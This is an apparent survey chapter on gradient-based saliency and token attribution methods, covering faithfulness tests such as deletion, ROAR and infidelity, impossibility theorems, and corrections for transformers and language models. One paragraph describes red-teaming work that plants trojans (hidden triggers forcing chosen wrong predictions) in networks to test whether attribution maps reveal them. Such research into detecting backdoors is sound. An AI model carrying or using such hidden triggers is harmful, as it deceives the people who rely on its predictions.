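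Adversarially trained networks did clearly better in the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, but adversarial training barely changed the score on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness, where higher is better. The score rose from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, stayed at 0.13 on Imagenette and fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST. Smoothing raised the score to 0.19 on Imagenette and by 0.01 to 0.02 on the other two data sets.

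In a survey, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 without knowing which network produced them. Their trust in the classification, rated on a five-point scale, averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's maps easiest to understand. But the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on both data sets, so the clearer maps increased trust in the less accurate networks.

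### A clearer map of a different network

Explaining an existing network with the map from a robustly trained copy can mislead, as an example by Tsipras and colleagues shows. The class is 1 or −1, and one feature matches it 95% of the time. Suppose each of 10,000 other features is normally distributed around 0.04 times the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one of them matches the class only 51.6% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99.9% of the time.

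An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 moves that average from 0.04 to −0.04, so the prediction is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier reaches this accuracy. The robust classifier's map has one bright feature, while the ordinary classifier's map spreads its scores over thousands. Each map is correct for its own classifier, but the robust map does not show what evidence the ordinary classifier uses.

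Adversarial training also changes what real networks rely on. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) replaced the textures of photographs while preserving the shapes. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary network still recognised 7.3% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Networks trained adversarially with a per-pixel budget and a multi-step attack recognised 18–21%. A deliberately undertrained network with similar accuracy to these recognised only 7.2%, so lower accuracy does not explain the difference. Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarial training makes networks depend less on texture and more on shape, which fits the outlines in their saliency maps.

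If the robust network makes the actual decisions, its gradient describes the right model, but someone still has to judge whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and Zhu, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4% with the smallest per-pixel budget and to 86.3% with the largest.

A clear and stable map can still point to the wrong evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, argue that training for stability does not stop a network from relying on the background. They add a training term that rewards maps for matching a mask of the meaningful region. This may lead the network to use that region, but a network can also keep nearly all its accuracy while producing misleading maps, as the altered networks in the previous section did. A map that matches the mask after this training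 is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses the region.

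## How are maps tested, and what have the tests found?

Maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels a trained network relies on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate it. Reading the weights does not settle the matter either. Even in the suppressor model x₁ − x₂, whether a map should highlight x₂ depends on what the map is meant to show.

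Researchers test maps indirectly. They remove highlighted pixels, compare the map's scores with measured changes in the output, place evidence at a known location in the input, or ask people to perform a task using the map. Weight randomisation and stability measures can expose a bad map, but they cannot show that a map highlights the right pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test paints over pixels in order of attribution, and the insertion test adds them to a blank image in the same order. Both record the probability of the class after each step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed both as automatic alternatives to comparing maps with outlines drawn by people. Each score is the average probability along the way:

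score = (1/S) · Σₛ p(xₛ), for s = 1, …, S

where xₛ is the image after s steps and p is the probability of the class. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. S is usually the number of pixels, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

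Kowsar and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, using ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 |
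| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |

Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all eleven methods and the worst deletion score. SmoothGrad scored better than Integrated Gradients on insertion but worse on deletion. An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), found the same pattern for these two methods on ImageNet (0.34 against 0.27 for insertion, 0.033 against 0.029 for deletion), CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The differences are small compared with the variation between photographs, but they are in the same direction each time.

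*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that insertion and deletion favor different maps because they start from different images. Insertion starts from a black image, where a spread-out map quickly supplies a rough version of the whole object. Deletion starts from the original photograph, where a sharp map can remove a few decisive pixels. The paper prefers deletion because its early images stay close to the one the user wants explained. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) also leans toward deletion, and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores.

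The replacement colour also affects the result. In the small network from the first section, the output at (1, 0.5) is 1, and painting either pixel black lowers it to 0, so both rankings get the same deletion score. If the replacement is grey (0.5), removing x₁ first lowers the output to 0.5, while removing x₂ first leaves it at 1 because x₂ is already grey. A map that ranks x₁ first therefore scores better.

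Results from photographs may not carry over to other images. On a set of breast ultrasound images, Grad-CAM had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score of the eleven methods, the reverse of its result on ImageNet. Six of the other methods had deletion scores above 0.9. The network must have kept its prediction with most of the image removed, so these scores depend at least as much on how it treats nearly empty images as on the maps. On two of the other medical sets, the ResNet-50 assigned almost every image to one class, and the benchmark still ranked the methods.

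The main weakness of both tests is that they use nearly empty images, which the network never saw in training. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%, so the damaged images still contained most of the information needed to classify them. More than four-fifths of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such images.

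### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), around this finding. ROAR trains new networks on masked images and tests them on images masked in the same way, as does DiffROAR, which Shah and colleagues adapted from it. ROAR masks an image by replacing the pixels that the map ranks highest, for example the top 90%, with the average colour. A large drop in accuracy counts in favour of the map.

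They applied this to 18 variants of attribution methods on three data sets and trained five networks for each setting. They also tried the opposite test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The table compares the two tests on Food 101, a set of food photographs that an ordinary network classifies with 84.5% accuracy. In both columns, the new network receives 10% of the pixels.

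| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top 10% | Accuracy with the top 90% removed (ROAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| Raw gradient | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad, squared before averaging | 73.1% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 74.2% | 15.7% |

In the ROAR column, raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all do worse than random rankings. The same was true on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, where accuracy fell from 66.7% to 38.1% with random rankings, but only to 56.1% with raw gradients, 60.3% with Integrated Gradients and 65.0% with SmoothGrad. Squared SmoothGrad, which squares the gradients before averaging them, lowered accuracy to 12.4%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the basic methods find informative pixels no better than chance, and that only VarGrad and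 squared SmoothGrad are clearly better than guessing.

The first column suggests a milder reading. The 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranks highest support almost full accuracy, and so do the 10% that it ranks lowest. These rankings keep the sign of the scores, so the lowest-ranked pixels have the most negative scores and may be as informative as the highest-ranked ones. They remain in the image when the top 90% are removed. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, so that pixels were ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign, the basic methods did better than random, but only slightly. Part of the poor result therefore comes from the treatment of signs.

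The two columns also rank the methods differently. SmoothGrad ranks best when the top pixels are kept and worst when they are removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that removing the top pixels from VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad takes out whole objects, while the other methods' top pixels are scattered over the image. A new network can probably infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot restore a missing object.

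*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) isolated this effect by removing pixels in two ways that ignore the network. On another set of bird photographs, new networks reached 62.0% accuracy after a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but only 5.3% after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Because ROAR treats lower accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, it would rate the random rectangle as excellent.

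They then blurred existing maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network for a given image. Yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce distortions from removing pixels. Across methods, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

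An example by Song and colleagues shows that a map can score higher when it doesn't depend on the network at all. Each input consists of two independent coin flips, and the first determines the class. One map highlights whichever feature a particular model uses. Another always highlights the first feature, whatever the model. Removing the feature that the second map highlights destroys all the information about the class, so the second map scores higher.

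Smoothness may also explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). When pixels were removed in the order Integrated Gradients ranked them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, and the paper's own maps performed as well as Grad-CAM's once they were smoothed.

*GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the data set, which may not be the ones that the original network uses. DiffROAR has the same limitation. An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to defend retraining shows the difference. They generated data with 16 features, of which four depend on the class and all may contain a shared noise. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy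 fell as soon as removal began, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR, which is right if importance means information about the class. But the 12 features are suppressors, which the original model uses to cancel the shared noise, so removing them damages its predictions. Deletion measures how much the existing model depends on the features, though unfamiliar inputs limit this measurement. ROAR measures how well a new model performs when it is trained without them.

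Two other effects can make a good map look bad. If the same evidence appears in several places, accuracy may not drop until every copy is removed, so Hooker and colleagues measure it at several levels of removal. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For example, if a map traces a bird precisely, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can use to identify the bird.

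### Comparing scores with changes in the output

Deletion and ROAR use only the order of the pixels. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test the size of the scores. Their measure, infidelity, treats the scores as a prediction of how much the output will fall when the input changes from x to x − I, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[(I·A(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

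Here A(x) lists each feature's score per unit of change, and E averages over the changes I that the researcher chooses to test. A perfect map would give a value of zero.

For the small network at (1, 0.5), suppose the test paints x₁, x₂ or both black with equal probability. The output falls by 1 in every case. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives scores of (0.2, 0.8), which we divide by the pixel values to get (0.2, 1.6) per unit.

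| Scores per unit | Predicted fall: x₁ removed | x₂ removed | Both removed | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Best possible (0.67, 1.33) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.11 |

No pair of scores predicts all three changes. The raw gradient would have an infidelity of 0 if the test removed only one feature at a time, and 1 if it always removed both. Integrated Gradients would have an infidelity of 0.34 in the first case and 0 in the second.

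Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. For tiny changes to one feature, the best explanation approaches the raw gradient. For a single jump from the input to a baseline, every complete method is optimal once its scores are converted to this form. Setting one feature at a time to zero favours occlusion, and a certain weighting of feature subsets gives the Shapley values used in SHAP. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a user can state which changes matter and derive a method from them. For photographs they recommend removing squares, because removing scattered pixels makes little difference when their neighbours remain.

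In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, infidelity differed little between methods. On the ResNet-50 it was 0.087 for raw gradients, 0.083 for Integrated Gradients and 0.075 for SmoothGrad, and all eleven methods scored between 0.075 and 0.090. The standard deviation between photographs was more than ten times that range. The benchmark also rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing any measure, which discards the sign and size that infidelity is meant to test. In the small network, the raw gradient (1, 2) and the Integrated Gradients scores (0.2, 0.8) both become (0, 1).

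The benchmark ranks each method on six measures and averages the ranks. Two of the measures have identical values in every row, so one result counts twice. By this average, guided backpropagation came first on the ResNet-50, even though its maps hardly depend on a network's top layers, and it came last on a vision transformer. The average is a poor way to choose a method because it combines tests that measure different things.

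### Planted evidence and practical tasks

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by planting features in the data, because they then know where a map should be dark or bright. The corner patch and the null block of BlockMNIST cannot help identify the class, and the patterns in the backdoor benchmark by Yang and colleagues demonstrably switch the prediction.

Tests that use planted features need a check on whether the network uses the feature. A network trained on watermarked images may rely on the watermark, the object or both, and the only way to find out is to change the watermark and see whether the output changes. Planted patterns are also usually simpler and stronger than natural evidence, so a method that finds a bright square may still miss a slight change in the texture of a lung.

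Other studies test whether maps help with a task. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues gave networks known faults. Maps could reveal that a network relied on the background, but they did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. In a related experiment, people failed to recognise defective networks from the maps and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

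The background is an easy case, because a person who suspects it knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and co-workers tested cases where the user does not know what the misleading cue might be. The methods were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur covers the whole image, so bright pixels cannot mark it clearly. Some maps also made a network appear to rely on a cue when it did not.

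Casper and co-workers' *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on networks with planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong prediction. The methods often failed to highlight the triggers, even in images that contained them. This task was easier than a real audit, because an auditor looking for a real trojan would not have such images.

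*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. All eight located the disease less accurately than networks trained to locate it, and each failed at least one test of localisation, dependence on the weights or consistency. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven were less accurate than the radiologists, particularly for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities.

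These results are a good reason not to rely on maps to locate disease. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, not which parts of the image the network used. If a network bases its prediction on the hospital's watermark, a faithful map should highlight the watermark and not the lung.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed encountered such disagreements in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the same study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction.

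Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The raw gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give different scores for the small network at (1, 0.5), and each correctly measures something different. Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that their scores are correct, since most gradient methods give the suppressor in x₁ − x₂ a large score.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different methods agree more. Agreement can increase because the network becomes more linear, which makes its sensitivities differ less from point to point. As with adversarial training, the new maps would describe a different network from the one whose maps disagreed.

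### What a complete and linear score cannot tell

Even a perfectly computed attribution score may not answer a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study a user who sees only the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output would respond if feature j changed by up to some distance δ. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, or a doctor might ask whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the output.

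The user must decide which of two behaviours a model has, such as "the output rises with the feature" or "the output falls". Bilodeau and colleagues measure a decision rule by how often it correctly recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over all models that behave that way. Tossing a coin gives 50% for each behaviour, and always giving the same answer gives 100% for one and 0% for the other, so the two rates add up to 100% in both cases. The theorem is that no decision rule using a method that is both complete and linear can have a higher total.

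"Complete" means the same as before, except that when there are several baselines, their average output replaces the single baseline's output. "Linear" here means that if the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and that some of the baseline's values lie farther than δ from the input. The possible models must also include functions that follow either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Even modest ReLU networks can represent such functions.

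Three functions of a single feature show the idea behind the proof. The input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know how the function behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. Each function consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.9, the first starting at x = 0.

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 0.9 | Value at 1 | Value at 1.1 | Integrated Gradients | Raw gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
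| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have the same score, although one rises around the input and the other falls. A and C have different scores even though they behave identically around the input. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so SHAP with the same baseline would give the same scores. We can combine any local behaviour with any score by changing the function's values away from the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model may depend on feature j alone.

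We therefore cannot conclude from a positive score that raising the feature raises the output, or from a score of zero that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from the result. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which they say makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

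### What the theorem leaves open

Integrated Gradients still correctly divides the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline among the features, and a user may legitimately want to know that division. The theorem also does not apply if the user knows that the model belongs to a simple class. For a linear model, dividing each feature's score by its change from the baseline gives the exact weight. The theorem does not cover conclusions drawn from the maps of several inputs either, because it assumes that the user sees the map of only one.

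The theorem does not apply to the raw gradient because the gradient is not complete. In the table above, it distinguishes A from B and gives A and C the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, if δ is small enough, the gradient can perfectly separate features with almost no local effect from features with a larger one. As stated, this result is too strong for very flexible models, because for any fixed δ, a ReLU network can be flat at the input and turn steep within that distance. The result holds for a particular ReLU network as long as the change stays within one linear region, or for models whose gradients change at a limited rate.

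A worst-case theorem could be irrelevant to the networks that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested how well attributions predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether changing it would have an unusually large effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, where the models were probably simpler.

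On images, all the methods, including the raw gradient, performed close to chance. The features were single pixels, whose effects can be tiny, and Bilodeau and colleagues ran into rounding errors with smaller changes. The result therefore shows that a map is a poor guide to how a moderate change to one pixel will affect the model's output, but the experiment did not test whether a map can identify a region that matters as a whole.

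Their alternative is to test the network directly. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, the user changes the watermark's pixels in many ways, runs the network on each version and checks whether the output changes. This approach gives no false positives. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, each run also reduces the chance of missing a real effect.

The guarantee requires many runs. For ten pixels, each changed by up to 5%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% effect on the output at least 90% of the time, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A user with a specific suspicion often needs far fewer, for example by replacing the whole watermark with the background from other X-rays. A map can help the user choose where to try this first. The replacement still has to look like something that might have appeared in the training data,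 or the experiment has the same problem as deletion.

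## Do gradient attributions work for transformers and language models?

Language models read text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The smallest possible change replaces it with another token. Gradients require continuous inputs, so software computes them with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. Every calculation after the lookup is differentiable. An embedding with 2,048 entries has 2,048 partial derivatives, which the method must reduce to one score for the token.

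### One score per token

Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient of the output with respect to it. One common score is the gradient's norm ‖g‖, which is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the embedding moves. Another is the dot product g·e, which is gradient × input summed over the embedding's entries. It estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

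The two scores can rank tokens differently, as an example with two-entry embeddings shows:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3 |

The output is very sensitive to the second entry of A's embedding, but that entry is already 0, so shrinking the embedding has no effect on the output. The norm also discards the sign, as a map of absolute values does.

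The effect of replacing one token with another has a different first-order estimate, g·(e′ − e), where e′ is the new embedding. If a third token has the embedding (2, 1), replacing A with it raises the output by an estimated 3, while replacing B with it changes nothing. These estimates may be inaccurate because two tokens' embeddings may be too far apart for a linear approximation.

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient norm with gradient × input on six language models and two kinds of text. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The norm did better in six of the twelve combinations of model and text.

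Integrated Gradients has an additional difficulty with text. On the straight line from a zero baseline to A's embedding, the halfway point is (1, 0), which belongs to no token, so the model never learned to handle it. Images are less affected because a half-dark photograph is still a possible photograph. SmoothGrad's noisy copies of embeddings have the same problem. In 2021, Sanyal and Ren proposed a version of Integrated Gradients that keeps the intermediate points close to real word embeddings.

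### Which output to explain

A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so there are many outputs one could differentiate. The simplest choice is the logit of a single token. Liu and colleagues call the norm of this gradient the Semantic Scope. In one of their examples, a small LLaMA model's prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" depended most on "the South".

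To explain a whole response, we can use the log-probability of the sequence. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, write it with the chain rule of probability:

log P(r₁, …, rₙ | prompt) = Σₖ log P(rₖ | prompt, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

The gradient of this sum is the sum of the gradients, so opposite effects can cancel. If changing a prompt token would make the first sentence of an answer more likely and the second equally less likely, the token scores zero. Computing a separate gradient for each response token avoids this, but requires one backward pass per token.

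The calculation also keeps the response fixed. Suppose a model answers a question about France with "Paris" and mentions Paris again later. The second mention may depend mainly on the first, so the question gets little attribution for it, even though the model would not have mentioned Paris at all without the question.

Shilpika and colleagues score prompt tokens without gradients. For each token, they compare the probability of the response with its average probability over all tokens that could appear in that position, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual token and 0.2 on average, the score is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1. The method compares real tokens with each other, but an exact calculation has to consider the whole vocabulary.

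When many next tokens are acceptable, as in translation, the logit of any one of them is an arbitrary choice. Liu and colleagues' Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution instead. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so its gradient at the original input is zero. The first useful term is quadratic:

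KL ≈ ½ · δᵀJᵀFJδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here δ is a small change to one token's embedding, p is the list of next-token probabilities, and W is the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state (its last internal vector) into logits. J contains the derivatives of that hidden state with respect to the embedding. The Fisher Scope finds the direction u in which changing the hidden state alters the probabilities most, and gives the token the score ‖uᵀJ‖. F depends only on W and p, so one backward pass is enough.

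Unlike the Semantic Scope, the Fisher Scope also ignores any amount added equally to every logit, because the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ maps such a change to zero.

Their third option, the Temperature Scope, explains the model's confidence. It differentiates the length of the final hidden state, because lengthening that vector without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor and sharpens the distribution. It suits forecasts of number sequences, where the user wants to know which earlier values made the model certain. But it doesn't capture changes in confidence caused by changes in the hidden state's direction.

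### Can second derivatives find what the gradient misses?

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) argues that first derivatives are not enough for language models, because a token can have a gradient of zero and still matter. The method adds a term based on the Hessian. At the top of a smooth peak, for example, the slope is zero, but the curvature shows that moving in either direction lowers the output.

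Their own example of a flat region, the softplus function ln(1 + eᶻ) at z = −10, is less favourable. The slope and second derivative there are both about 0.000045. Raising z to 0 increases the output by 0.69, but the first-order estimate of this increase is 0.0005. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to only 0.003, because the curvature at the input doesn't reflect a rise that begins far away.

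HETA's score for a token is

M · (βS + γI)

where S measures the curvature, I is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token, and M measures how much information could flow from the token to the prediction through attention. The weights β and γ are both 0.5. HETA therefore also removes tokens and observes the result, so its performance does not by itself show the value of second derivatives. Pramanik and colleagues report that leaving out any of the three parts made the scores worse.

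### Why transformer layers upset the accounting

In a ReLU network, gradient × input and the bias terms add up to the output. Transformers contain three operations that break this rule. Attention gives each token information from others through a weighted average of their value vectors. Layer normalisation divides a token's internal values by a measure of their spread. Gated activations multiply a value by a number that depends on that value.

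Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, analyse how each operation distorts the total. These small examples show the effect:

| Operation | Input | Output | Sum of gradient × input | Sum after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, x₁x₂ | (2, 3) | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Normalisation, x₁/√((x₁² + x₂²)/2) | (1, 7) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gate, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

In the product, each factor gets credit for the whole output, so the total is twice as large as it should be. To correct this, LibraGrad halves both gradients. In the normalisation, doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged, so the positive and negative scores cancel exactly. LibraGrad prevents this by treating the divisor as a constant. It also treats the nonlinear factor in the gate as a constant.

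Normalisation also undermines Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 7), the output is 0.2 everywhere except at the start, and the gradient grows without limit near zero. The scores are (0.88, −0.88) with 50 steps and (1.33, −1.33) with 500, and they never sum to 0.2. Real software adds a tiny constant to the divisor, so the output rises very steeply near zero instead of jumping. In seven vision transformers, Mehri and colleagues found that the total of the scores differed from the output by an average of 6.2 for Integrated Gradients and 8.3 for gradient × input.

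Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, correct the same operations with new rules for LRP, which passes shares of the output backward. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes the result as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which needs one backward pass. AttnLRP and LibraGrad treat normalisation alike, but they differ on attention. LibraGrad treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then passes the second half through the softmax that produced them:

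Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where xᵢ is an input to the softmax, sᵢ is the matching output, and R′ is the relevance that arrives from above.

The difference matters for tokens that direct attention. If a user asks for the colour of a car, the word "car" may determine which earlier sentence the model attends to, while the word "red" in that sentence supplies the answer. If the attention weights are treated as constants, "car" gets no credit for directing attention to that sentence.

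None of these corrected scores measures the network's sensitivity. In the normalisation example, raising x₂ from 7 to 8 lowers the output from 0.2 to 0.175, but the corrected rule gives x₂ a score of zero. Myana and colleagues warn that altered backward passes need careful interpretation, so they use ordinary gradients in their own method.

### How much the corrections help

Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from texts in two orders, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area is better. These are the results for LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters:

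| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Earlier LRP with constant attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

In a question-answering test, Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in the text. With Mixtral 8x7b, which routes each token through a choice of subnetworks, AttnLRP succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the earlier LRP version and 56% for gradient × input. With Flan-T5-XL, which has a simpler design, AttnLRP led the earlier version by only 94% to 91%. The test assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer, which they acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

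The evidence for LibraGrad comes only from vision models. On a deletion test where higher is better, the correction raised the average score for gradient × input from 30.7 to 45.1, compared with 25.4 for random rankings. FullGrad+, which also adds up scores from the internal layers and biases, rose from 40.6 to 64.2. On one model, Mehri and colleagues switched off the corrections one at a time. The score fell from 71.7 to 49.9 without the correction for normalisation, almost to the uncorrected 48.0. It fell to 65.2 without the attention correction and barely changed without the one for gated activations.

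The two papers disagree about whether AttnLRP outperforms a method that combines attention with gradients. On a base-sized vision transformer, Achtibat and colleagues scored AttnLRP at 6.19 and the other method at 2.60. Mehri and colleagues found the reverse, with 38.5 for AttnLRP and 58.2 for the other method. They used different tests, and AttnLRP's result also depends on its settings. For images, Achtibat and colleagues add the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. Adding this rule to the earlier version of LRP raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, so nearly all of AttnLRP's advantage over that version on images came from the rule, not from the new treatment of attention. Rules that favour positive contributions can also make maps for different classes more alike, and a deletion test may not detect this.

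Some difficulties are specific to images. According to *DAVE*, splitting an image into patches and passing information between them through attention create regular patterns in pixel-level attribution maps, so many methods score only whole patches.

### Comparisons on language models

In 2022, Bastings and co-workers tested attribution methods on text classifiers with planted shortcuts. They inserted tokens that determined the label, trained BERT and an older type of network on the altered texts, and checked whether each method ranked the inserted tokens highest. Some popular versions of these methods did poorly even with the simplest shortcuts. The researchers recommended repeating the test for every new combination of task and model.

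The newer comparisons on generative models mostly rely on removing tokens. These are some of Liu and colleagues' results, with the fall in log-probability shown as a positive number, so higher is better:

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Gradient × input | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
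| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |

All the gradient methods find tokens that matter far more than random ones. The differences between the methods are smaller, and their ranking changes with the model. Integrated Gradients ranked last of the five on LLaMA and first on Gemma. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, however, it far outperformed gradient × input on LLaMa 2.

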